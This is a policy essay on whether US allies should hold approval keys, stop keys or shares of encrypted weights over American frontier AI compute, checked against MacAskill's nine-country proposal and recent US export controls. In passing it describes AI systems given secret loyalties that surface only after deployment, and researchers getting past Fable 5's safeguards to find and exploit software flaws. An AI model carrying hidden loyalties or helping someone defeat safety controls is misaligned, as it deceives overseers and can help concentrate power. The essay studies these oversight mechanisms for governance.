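# Which allies should hold keys over US frontier AI compute

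## What it would mean for an ally to hold a key

Developers train and run the most capable AI models on very large clusters of specialised chips, and most of the largest clusters are in the United States. Some writers on AI governance propose that US allies should hold keys to them. A key is a technical power held by one party. Either nobody can use a cluster or model without it, or its holder can use it to shut one down. The keyholder is the government, or the office within it, that holds the key. Nobody has built such a system, and no foreign government has a technical veto over an American AI cluster.

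The idea comes from compute governance, the study of how states might regulate AI through the computing power ("compute") it needs. Chips are easier to regulate than data or algorithms because a regulator can count and withhold them, and only a few firms can make the best ones. Most work in the field concerns dangerous models or treaties between rival powers. Allied keys would be a way to use the same tools to stop an American president, official or company head from single-handedly using the largest clusters to seize power.

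### Why put a check abroad

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) argues that a very small group, or a single person, could seize power even in an established democracy by using AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. It identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the greatest danger. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed soldiers, civil servants and workers, and enough of them could refuse. An AI workforce that obeys one leader removes that check. Developers could also give AI systems secret loyalties that go undetected in testing and emerge only after a military has deployed them. A few insiders could also keep the strongest capabilities for themselves and use them to plan a takeover.

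The researchers estimate that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system. Those copies would run on chips, so whoever controlled a large cluster would have a workforce on the scale of a country's.

Forethought recommends mostly domestic remedies: rules that forbid AI systems to assist a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, closer legislative oversight, and several independent suppliers for military AI. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while seizing power. In one of its scenarios, a popular president orders AI systems into every part of the executive branch, with only minimal checks on legality. Officials resign and the press protests, but the judges, under pressure from the president, let the plan go ahead.

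In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a stronger domestic check. If the US government brought the most advanced AI development into a single project, a board of technical experts would have authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models. The board would in effect hold an approval key, though without hardware to enforce it. She also lists an internal power grab among the emergencies the project should plan for. But the board would depend on Congress and the courts, which a would-be autocrat would be trying to capture.

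A foreign keyholder is outside the president's chain of command, since a president can dismiss an American official but not the British cabinet. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill sketches a joint AI project with nine founding countries and gives two more arguments for involving other countries. Each country fears domination by the others, so each will insist on checks. And because few leaders of democracies want to rule as autocrats, the median leader of a group is much less likely to want to than one leader picked at random.

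The obvious objection to giving Britain a key is that American voters did not elect the British cabinet. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, treats a recent export-control directive as an expression of the control the US government can exert over any AI company. That control now runs outward from Washington, and if allies held keys, Washington would have to accept some control over itself.

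### What the keyholder would hold

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes how several parties could share the "start switch" of a large AI run using digital signatures. Each keyholder has a pair of linked numbers, keeps the private one secret, and has the public one placed on the chips. Only the private number can produce a valid signature, and anything with the public number can check it. An operator who wants to start a run tells the keyholders what they need to know about it, and each signs or declines. The chips begin processing only after verifying enough signatures, which in the paper's version means one from every party.

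The holder of an **approval key** must consent before a training run, a large deployment or the decryption of a model goes ahead.

A **stop key** lets its holder shut down a cluster that is already running. The owner of the chips controls which messages reach them, so it could block an "off" signal sent from an allied capital. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires. The holder stops the cluster by declining to renew it.

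Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a circuit design that spreads thousands of small security blocks across each chip, each controlling a simple operation the chip needs. Each block starts with a usage allowance of zero. To raise it, the block generates a random number and sends it to whoever grants permission, who returns a signed licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance, which then falls by one with each authorised operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the operation it controls. Petrie estimates that 10,000 such blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The design can also require several parties to agree on each licence.

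The same signature can therefore be used to approve work or to stop it, depending on how often the keyholder must renew it. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken communications link does not halt legitimate work. The drawback is that the cluster may keep running for days after a keyholder stops signing.

A **share of encrypted model weights** protects the finished model instead of the machines. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever has them can run it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) lists "model locking" among its proposed controls. The weights stay encrypted, and several parties can divide the power to decrypt them. MacAskill wants both shared weights and kill switches, explicitly to guard against the United States taking full control of the project's data centres. Once the holders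 agree to decrypt the weights, a share no longer gives its holder any control, so it cannot then serve as a stop key.

Sastry and colleagues called their own idea speculative and thought that only extreme scenarios might justify it. Their precedent is the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that opens only when several authorised people act together. The United States fitted such locks in the 1960s to weapons it kept in Europe, so that nobody there could use them without a code from the American side. An allied key over American chips would reverse that relationship, and there is no comparable case of Washington accepting a foreign lock on one of its own strategic assets.

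Sastry and colleagues warn mainly about the power that shared control gives to keyholders. It makes it harder for one actor to do something drastic alone, but it may also "concentrate enormous power" in every party with a veto. They note that in other fields, well-meant vetoes have blocked progress, including progress towards the goals the vetoes were supposed to serve. An ally with a key could delay a medical model because of an unrelated dispute over fishing quotas.

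A keyholder cannot judge a training run without knowing something about it, and that information may be a trade secret or a military secret. Cryptographic proofs might one day confirm a fact about a run without revealing anything else, but until then someone in the allied government has to see the information itself.

### How many signatures

The threshold is the number of keyholders who must agree before something happens. If a run needs *k* signatures out of *n*, blocking it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals, or just one if every keyholder must sign.

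Suppose the United States and two allies each hold a key, and an American president wants to start a run he should not. The American signature is then certain, so only the allies can stop the run. Suppose also that each ally has a one in ten chance of wrongly signing, independently of the other. If two of the three signatures are required, the president needs only one ally, and his chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent. If all three are required, he needs both allies, and his chance falls to 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent.

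If each ally has a one in ten chance of wrongly refusing a run that should go ahead, the two-of-three rule blocks the run only when both refuse, which happens 1 per cent of the time. Unanimity blocks it 19 per cent of the time. The figures are invented, but for any such figures, every step that makes abuse harder also makes obstruction easier.

The 1 per cent figure assumes that the two allies decide independently. If both follow the same lead, so that they always sign or refuse together, the president's chance under unanimity rises to 10 per cent, the same as with one key.

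*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers three large states or blocs whose chips all depend on permissions that lapse unless the parties extend them. Under majority rule, no single member can block an extension, but any two can refuse together and make demands of the third, such as sharing its technology. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto of their own. In an allied scheme, the United States would be the party facing such demands, so this is the first problem an American negotiator would raise.

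To limit the effects of a disagreement between keyholders, chips could fall back on a basic set of permissions, so that small clusters and models already judged safe keep running. A dispute between governments would then freeze new training runs, but hospitals and firms could keep using the AI they already have. Aarne and Petrie think this fallback would be technically very hard to build into early versions.

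### What exists and what does not

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated twenty mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Multi-party signing of training runs received the lowest rating, with the remark that "No prototype exists". Nobody has settled how to manage the signing keys, what should happen when a signatory does not answer, how to choose the signatories, or how much delay the procedure would add. Ansari rated off-switches inside chips one step higher, as plausible but still needing research and a working prototype. He rated the engineering of remote disablement as research-stage but its politics as speculative, because many states would not accept a foreign-controlled switch.

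The engineers who favour such devices are more hopeful about what can eventually be built. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is technically feasible, though they expect strong physical security to take several years and early versions to fall short of it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers, lists protection against tampering by states among the open problems. Parts of the technology are already on sale. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 can prove to a remote party which software it is running, and that Intel has sold processors with features that a licence unlocks.

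Time is the harder constraint. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need eighteen months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. A programme that began at the end of 2026 would finish between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Forethought's researchers reported in April 2025 that many experts thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. On those dates, AI could easily become dangerous before allies held working keys.

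Human inspectors could come sooner. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, of which seven include inspectors on site and four include approval by an authority before training. An allied officer inside an American data centre could report a forbidden run but could not prevent it.

### American soil

Most frontier compute is in the United States, and an ally cannot send police to a data centre there, so its key works only as far as the hardware can withstand a government that has seized the building. Petrie designed his off-switch mainly to stop a secret private project with about a billion dollars to spend, and he treats a state openly trying to unlock chips it holds as the more ambitious case. A US president who defied the allies would fall into that second category. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge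 that, over a longer period, any state able to produce chips could leave the arrangement by making new ones without the locks.

MacAskill's project would place half of its compute in the United States and half in other founding countries. No such treaty is in prospect, so an allied key has to be useful with the clusters where they are. It could still delay the attempt and force it into the open. Ansari argues that such hardware should be held to the standard of nuclear inspection, which is to provide evidence of tampering, instead of having to resist it perfectly. A president who had to break a treaty and then spend weeks or months unlocking chips would give Congress, the courts, the armed forces and every ally warning of what he was doing. Whether that warning is enough depends on how many of them are still free to act.

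### The candidates and the four tests

The candidates come from a few overlapping groups. Most of these groups consist of treaty allies, countries the United States has promised by treaty to help defend.

- **Five Eyes** is the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and it grew out of Anglo-American codebreaking in the Second World War. Its members already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information, which is MacAskill's reason for including them among his founders.
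- **AUKUS** is the defence technology pact that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021. Its largest project is to equip Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and a second strand covers other advanced technologies, including AI.
- **NATO**, founded in 1949, joins the United States and Canada with thirty countries on the European side of the Atlantic. Its members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, but they differ widely in the health of their democracies and in how many American secrets they see.
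- **The Asian alliances** are separate treaties between Washington and individual countries, among them South Korea (signed in 1953) and Japan (1960). These treaties do not oblige Japan and South Korea to defend each other, and neither country belongs to Five Eyes.

Four tests for choosing keyholders follow from how the keys would work. The first is **trust with secrets**, meaning whether Washington would show a government what it must see to sign responsibly. The second is **democratic resilience**, meaning how well a country's elections, courts and legislature would withstand an attempt to concentrate power, since a keyholder ruled by an autocrat might sell its signature or use it as a weapon. The third is **independence from Washington**, meaning whether the government would refuse an American president who badly wanted its approval, as some governments did in 2026 when Washington asked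 to use bases on their soil. The fourth is **the effect of exclusion**. An ally left out may regard the scheme as a club, build its own AI, or, if it makes chips or chipmaking machines, withhold them.

Trust and independence are the hardest qualities to combine in a keyholder. The United States shares most with governments whose intelligence services and armed forces work inside American systems, and those governments would lose most if an angry president cut them off. A country with its own satellites, weapons and spies is freer to refuse, but it has had less need of American secrets and has usually received fewer of them. Adding more countries reduces the harm of leaving allies out, but each new keyholder is another place a secret can leak from and, if all keyholders must agree, another government that can stop everything.

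## The nine-country proposal and its arithmetic

William MacAskill's January 2026 note for Forethought contains the most concrete list of keyholders in print. It names nine founders, the United States and eight allies, and deals with the tension between trust and independence by mixing two kinds of ally. Four are Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, whose firms supply chipmakers with things they cannot easily buy elsewhere.

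The nine countries would jointly own a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which MacAskill defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. They would hire one or more existing developers and agree to ban frontier training runs outside the project. American companies own today's largest clusters, so an ally that wanted a key to those would be asking for control over property it doesn't own. Under MacAskill's plan, the allies would have paid for part of the compute they could switch off.

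He takes the design from Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the first global communications satellite network. In Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), he and his colleagues argue that allies need real influence over only a few decisions, and that the plan is more feasible if the United States makes the rest.

### Why these nine

The proposal includes the Five Eyes countries because they already share secrets. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite systems. An AGI project would involve far more of military value, and MacAskill and Hadshar expect fewer difficulties if only Five Eyes countries belong.

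The other four are on the list because they have what MacAskill calls "hard power" over AI development. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and German firms make the mirrors and lasers for those machines. South Korea produces most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japan produces many of the specialised chemicals and tools for chipmaking. These countries could threaten to withhold supplies from the United States, or to sell to China instead. Allies could also bar their citizens from American AI projects, close their markets to American AI, start a rival project of their own or, at the extreme, attack data centres.

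MacAskill concedes that most of this is far from anything governments would do today. He argues that a government would behave differently if it knew AGI was close and feared losing all its power to whichever country built it first. Because his plan leaves Washington in charge of most decisions, he thinks the threats might work even if they weren't very believable.

He wants the allies to form a coalition before they approach Washington, as the European countries did over Intelsat. The Europeans also considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, but dropped the idea because their technology was too far behind. Allies have more leverage in AI because the United States still needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories.

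Taiwan is not a founder, although its chipmaker TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, which gives it at least as much hard power as any firm in the four countries that qualified. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out to make China more likely to take part, since Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory. He assumes that Washington would refuse China a founder's seat, but he would encourage China to join as an ordinary member. Taiwan could buy in as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at Asia-Pacific economic summits, perhaps at a reduced price in return for providing chip factories.

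This reasoning suits a project that wants China to take part. Keys meant to restrain an American president do not need Chinese participation, so excluding Taiwan would mainly weaken the coalition. The allies' quickest threat is to stop deliveries of finished chips. A Dutch embargo would take much longer to hurt, since factories would keep using the machines they already have. Taiwan may still be a poor keyholder because it depends on American help against a Chinese invasion and would therefore find it hard to refuse an American president.

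MacAskill published the note as work in progress from a line of research he does not plan to continue, and he is sure that many of the specifics are wrong. He says the list of nine countries is unjust to most of the world's population and does not represent it, and he defends the list only as what may be feasible. Since first writing the note, he has become more hesitant about the whole idea. He now thinks it more likely that the speed-up from AI improving its own software will be fairly modest, and that companies will solve alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) for ordinary commercial reasons. He is also unsure that a single project would be better than well-regulated private companies, partly because a single project would concentrate the power that the keys are supposed to divide. He is more confident that somebody should work out a good design in advance,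 in case political opinion shifts suddenly.

### Who would decide what

Votes in MacAskill's project follow equity, and each founder invests in proportion to its share. The United States has 52 per cent. The other eight founders have 15 per cent, which must be their combined share because the total would otherwise exceed 100. Another 10 per cent goes to countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models themselves. Other governments, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages.

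If the eight allies split their 15 per cent of the investment equally, each would hold just under 2 per cent. On current trends, MacAskill writes, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project had to raise that sum, the United States would put in $520 billion and the eight allies $150 billion, or about $19 billion each. Only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment sit on the board. If the allies instead divided their share in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would fall well below 1 per cent, so it would be a founding member with a key but no board seat.

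The United States can decide most questions alone because it holds a simple majority of the votes. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These include deploying a model, releasing its weights, and setting limits on its "model spec", the document that describes how it should behave. One such limit would rule out an AI loyal to a single country or person. This would directly address the danger of secret loyalties, and several governments would have to agree to it.

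MacAskill's list of major decisions does not include starting a training run, so the allies would hold a key over deployment but apparently not over training. Members would need the project's permission to train any large model outside it (the draft threshold is 10²⁷ calculations), but the United States, with 52 per cent of the votes, could give itself permission. Enforcing the agreement against a member is a major decision, and the other members' 48 per cent falls short of the two-thirds required, so a US president who broke the rules could block the penalty.

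### Six of nine

Major decisions need a two-thirds vote, or six of the nine founders, so any four can block one. The four other Five Eyes members could do so on their own, as could the four chip-supply countries. An American president who wanted to deploy a model would need the support of five of the eight allies, including at least one from each group.

MacAskill applies the same fraction to the model weights, which would stay encrypted until two-thirds of the founders agreed to decrypt them. He suggests using Shamir's secret sharing, a method for dividing a secret so that a chosen number of holders can rebuild it and any smaller group learns nothing about it. For example, if the secret is the number 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it, the secret can be encoded as the point where a straight line, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, crosses the vertical axis. The holders receive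 the line's heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two holders can work out the line and find where it crosses the axis, but one holder can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any number.

For six of nine, the line becomes a curve, *y* = *s* + *a*₁*x* + … + *a*₅*x*⁵, where *s* is the key that decrypts the weights and the five coefficients *a*₁ to *a*₅ are random. It takes six points to determine the curve. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that even five holders working together cannot narrow down *s*.

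In this scheme, the American share counts the same as every other founder's. Of the 84 ways to pick six founders out of nine, 28 leave out the United States. Six allies could therefore decrypt the model without American consent and run it on the half of the project's machines located in allied countries. This would break the voting rules, which let the United States veto any deployment, but the encryption would not prevent it.

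No American negotiator would accept that, but the project could fix it simply by making the decryption key the sum of two numbers. The United States would hold one number, and the other would be divided among the eight allies so that any five could rebuild it. Decryption would then require the United States and at least five allies, so any four allies could still block a president.

| Decision | Rule | What the US needs | Allies sure to block it |
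|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday business | More than half of the votes | Nobody else | None can |
| Major decisions, as in the summary | Two-thirds of the votes and six of nine founders | At least five allies | Any four |
| Major decisions, as in the draft treaty | Two-thirds of the votes | Anything from nobody to all eight allies, depending on who owns the other shares | No fixed number |
| Decrypting the weights | Six of nine founders | Any five allies | Any four |

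### What the draft treaty leaves out

MacAskill ends his note with a plain-English draft treaty. It requires two-thirds of the votes for a major decision but omits the separate condition for the founders, the stop keys and the division of the weights. The only protection it keeps against an American takeover is placing half the compute abroad. He gives no reason for the difference and presents the draft as a fuller version of the same proposal, so the omissions are probably an oversight. They matter because, without the founders' condition, only the distribution of shares restrains Washington.

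If governments held every share, the United States would need another 14⅔ percentage points on top of its 52 to reach the two-thirds required for major decisions. The eight allies have 15 in all, so it would need every one of them, or votes from countries outside the founding group. But companies and individuals cannot vote. If they bought the whole 23 per cent on sale, the United States would hold 52 of every 77 voting shares, or 67.5 per cent, and could take every major decision alone.

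That result requires companies and individuals to hold at least 22 of the 23 points. It also assumes that countries in good standing can vote with their 10 per cent, whereas MacAskill promises non-members profits and access to AI without mentioning votes. If they have no votes, the American share rises to 52 out of 67, or 78 per cent, and Washington would reach two-thirds even if companies and individuals held only 12 of the 23 points.

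Unsold shares carry no votes. Since the project sells shares in stages, the United States might have a two-thirds majority from the first day, when the members choose a developer and write the first model's rules. Later it could look for friendly buyers. Keeping out a willing investor is a major decision, so the allies could not stop a government close to the president from buying 15 points and voting with him.

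None of this works if six of the nine founders must also agree, because nobody can buy a founder's place. For holding keys, requiring a set number of governments to agree protects the allies far better than basing votes on money.

### What Intelsat's allies could block

The interim agreement for Intelsat, MacAskill's model, took effect on 20 August 1964, the day it opened for signature, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Votes depended on each member's expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. According to Forethought, the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent however many countries joined.

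Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. For some, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed after sixty days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, and Washington had insisted on including them in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe. The Europeans could therefore delay a budget for sixty days, after which the United States could pass it with only the votes of Canada, Australia and Japan. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

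MacAskill's condition for founders is stricter than anything Washington accepted in 1964. A president would need five allies, where Intelsat required as few as three, and the requirement would not relax over time. Relaxing the rule after sixty days makes sense for budgets, because it keeps one bloc from paralysing the organisation. It would be almost useless for preventing a seizure of power, because the president could wait out the sixty days.

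The United States also had less to lose in 1964. It offered to share the system without much pressure from its allies, largely to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and its armed forces kept separate satellites for secret communications. Under MacAskill's proposal, members would give up frontier training outside the project, so the American government would have no frontier model of its own in reserve.

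The timing also makes the comparison less encouraging for the allies. The Europeans accepted a weak position in the interim agreement in return for a promise to renegotiate, and the permanent agreements, in force from 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent. MacAskill's draft follows the same sequence, with a permanent settlement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But if someone uses AGI to seize power, that could easily happen before the settlement, and allies who had given up early influence for later influence would have made a bad bargain.

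### Stop keys and where the machines stand

Keeping half of the compute in the United States makes MacAskill's plan more attractive to Washington, and electricity there is generally cheaper and easier to expand. The same advantages make it hard to build the other half abroad. The United States held almost three-quarters of the world's AI compute in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and its biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on clusters this year, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide. If the project took in all the American clusters from May 2025, the other founders would have to match them with about three times as much compute as all countries outside the United States, including China, had combined at the time.

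The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to the stop keys, but MacAskill does not say how many of them must act together. If one is enough, New Zealand could halt the whole project. The American president could too, or he might switch off only the allied half while his engineers worked on removing the locks from the half on American soil. If six must agree to a stop, he could keep everything running with the support of three allies.

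The philosopher Nick Bostrom specifies the threshold more exactly, though he wants stop keys in order to protect foreign investors. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI to companies whose shares people and governments worldwide can buy. Foreign investors would need some assurance that Washington will not confiscate their shares. To provide it, Bostrom imagines *M* countries that each send signed messages at regular intervals to American data centres, which keep running as long as at least *N* messages arrive. In his example, any two-thirds of the countries can stop the data centres together, but no country can do so alone.

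If MacAskill's eight allies hold the keys, a two-thirds threshold means it takes six refusals to stop the data centres. That is a high bar for stopping a president, who would need messages from only three compliant allies to continue. Requiring five messages (*N* = 5) would let any four allies stop him, the same number that can block a deployment under MacAskill's founders' rule. Bostrom names no countries, and he wants a high threshold so that no single foreign government can thwart an American project.

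MacAskill suspects that the United States would not accept stop keys. In a footnote he offers a milder version, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, who worked on *AI-Enabled Coups*. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the project's chips and could destroy only those chips if it thought others were breaking the agreement.

An ally could then no longer halt everyone else, and it would have a strong reason not to act lightly, since it would be destroying machines it had paid for and could do so only once. The technical demands are also lower, because a government can disable chips on its own territory by hand and doesn't need to fit those chips with a lock that an American laboratory couldn't break.

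How much this would hurt a president depends on the allies' share of the chips, which MacAskill does not give. If ownership followed the founders' equity, the eight allies would own 15 parts in 67, or about 22 per cent, and could destroy all of it, leaving the other 78 per cent in American hands. If ownership followed location, they could destroy half. Either way, the president would be slowed down but still have a very large cluster, and the allies would have lost their means of slowing him again.

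### Other lists of allies

Most writers who propose an allied AI project choose members for what they can contribute, and give them much less control. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes a partnership of the United States with Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European allies such as the Netherlands or France. Taiwan is included for its chip factories, while Germany and New Zealand are not mentioned. Britain and Canada would bring talented researchers and a long record of sharing intelligence with Washington.

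Belfield considers several voting systems and expects the United States to reject them all, because it could be deadlocked or outvoted. The United States would instead decide after notifying or consulting the others, and the clusters would stand on its soil under American guard. He still sees some protection in this, since several governments would have to see and discuss the evidence before a major step, and an unhappy ally could withdraw. Withdrawal is a real threat while the project still needs allied money and chips, but a president loses much less when a partner leaves after the clusters are finished.

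Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a looser list in 2024 in "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*. He includes Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their place in the chip supply chain, and NATO and other core democracies for their industry. He counts "helpful checks and balances" among the benefits of a coalition, but he does not describe votes or keys, and he wants the clusters in the United States.

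His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on nuclear weapons and promised not to use them against others without each other's consent. This gave Britain something like an approval key on paper, but nothing in the weapons enforced it. Belfield points out that after the war the Americans denied Britain and Canada access to the bomb they had helped to build. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) checked the essay's forecasts against events up to May 2026 and found that no coordinated coalition of democracies had formed.

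A month later the American government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading AI model, and cut off its allies as a side effect. *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026) responded with a plan for democracies to build frontier AI without the United States, at a cost of roughly $500 billion over four years. Because the coalition would face heavy American pressure, Leicht considers which governments would stay in it. His core members are the European Union, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join reliably, given their ties to Washington and their need for security guarantees. He also expects the United States to tempt individual members away with data centres and exemptions from export controls.

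Bargaining over a shared project is a milder test than building a rival one, but the same three governments are among the eight allies in MacAskill's proposal. If they sided with a US president, he would have four of the six founders he needed. The allies could no longer block him if two of Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands and Germany also joined him.

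## Which allies Washington has trusted with AI chips, models and data centres

Researchers drew up all the lists of allies described so far, and those lists are not binding. Since January 2025 the US government has itself decided which countries could buy unlimited AI chips, which could join its supply-chain pact and which could use its companies' strongest models. It also has to decide how much of the next generation of data centres it wants in allied countries. None of these decisions concerned keys, but they show which governments American officials are willing to have near frontier compute.

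### The eighteen countries of the Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to every country except those officials trusted most. The law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* lists the eighteen in this top tier: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. They include all eight allies in MacAskill's proposal.

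The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the eighteen allies were chosen because they had strong systems for protecting technology and their technology industries fitted American security and foreign policy interests. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) adds that the government rated the risk of exporting to them as low partly because they had measures against diversion, the resale or smuggling of chips to places such as China.

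The Code of Federal Regulations' *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* let a company located in the top tier buy any number of chips without a licence, unless it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside that tier. The company had to certify that, without American permission, it would not transfer the chips to anyone outside the tier or rent them to outsiders for training the largest models. A Polish company's German subsidiary did not qualify, and a Dutch cloud provider would have needed permission to rent its chips to a Polish laboratory for a frontier training run.

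Top-tier companies could also receive the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers keep the weights secret) if they stored them in a secure facility. This part of the rule came closest to giving allies keys, since a company in Tokyo or Toronto could lawfully have held a complete American frontier model. But the exemption did not oblige any developer to share its weights, and it gave foreign governments no say over what happened in the United States.

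In most other countries, buyers without special status could together import up to 50,000 advanced chips per country, or 100,000 if the country's government signed an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the limit. Companies that met strict security standards could buy more, and those based in close allies could place up to 7 per cent of their worldwide AI capacity in a single country. The White House said the aim was to strengthen American and allied leadership "while keeping frontier training at home".

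The rule put 12 of the United States' 31 NATO allies in the top tier and left out the other 19: Albania, Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia and Turkey. Iceland, Luxembourg and Portugal were founding members of the alliance, while Finland and Sweden, which were in the top tier, joined in 2023 and 2024. A US defence commitment evidently did not settle whether a country could buy unlimited chips. The top tier also included Ireland, which is neutral, and Taiwan, with which the United States has no defence treaty.

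The tiers also split the European Union, with only ten of its 27 members in the top tier. *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, noted that this fractured the EU's internal market. The same problem would arise if Washington gave keys to only some EU countries, although a key is a power for one government to exercise, and its neighbours could still buy the same chips.

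On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency, said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". It promised a replacement and a strategy for working with "trusted foreign countries", but named none. The text of the exemption was still in the federal regulations in August 2026, but Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) confirms that the agency had stopped enforcing the worldwide licence requirement. Poland can now buy chips on the same terms as Germany. The top tier therefore reflected the judgement of one administration, and the next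 abandoned it within four months.

### Pax Silica

The Trump administration's own grouping is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its founding declaration with the United States. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) followed in January 2026 and India in February. The European Union and several European governments joined in late June.

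The declaration states shared aims but gives members no votes and sets no penalties, so a government that ignored it would break no law. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) welcome the declaration as a first step. They found few signs of how Washington would put a wider coalition into effect, apart from a planned investment consortium and a programme to promote American AI exports. They also suspect that, for data centres, the administration is mostly interested in the Gulf.

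Pax Silica's members help to secure the minerals, machines and components that American AI companies need, but Washington does not promise them access to the models those companies build. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, the Europeans signed while the White House was restricting their access to the most powerful models. An executive at the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments had decided to join the pact, work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't".

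Four of MacAskill's eight allies were among the first to sign. This is weak evidence that they are fit to hold keys, because the administration picked partners for what they could supply, build or finance. Qatar and the UAE, both hereditary monarchies, signed about five months before the European Union did.

### The cut-off of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the US developer of Claude, to stop foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had safeguards that made it suitable for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to vetted organisations, which used it to find and fix security flaws.

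Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to look for software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the loophole was narrow and that most of its models could find the same flaw. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, so a British engineer living in California lost access along with the British government. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

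*The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) calls this the first time the US government had used export controls to pull a working AI model off the market. The order made no exception for any ally. Under the Diffusion Rule, companies in eighteen countries could have stored a frontier model's weights on their own machines, but seventeen months later the order barred citizens of those countries from using such a model.

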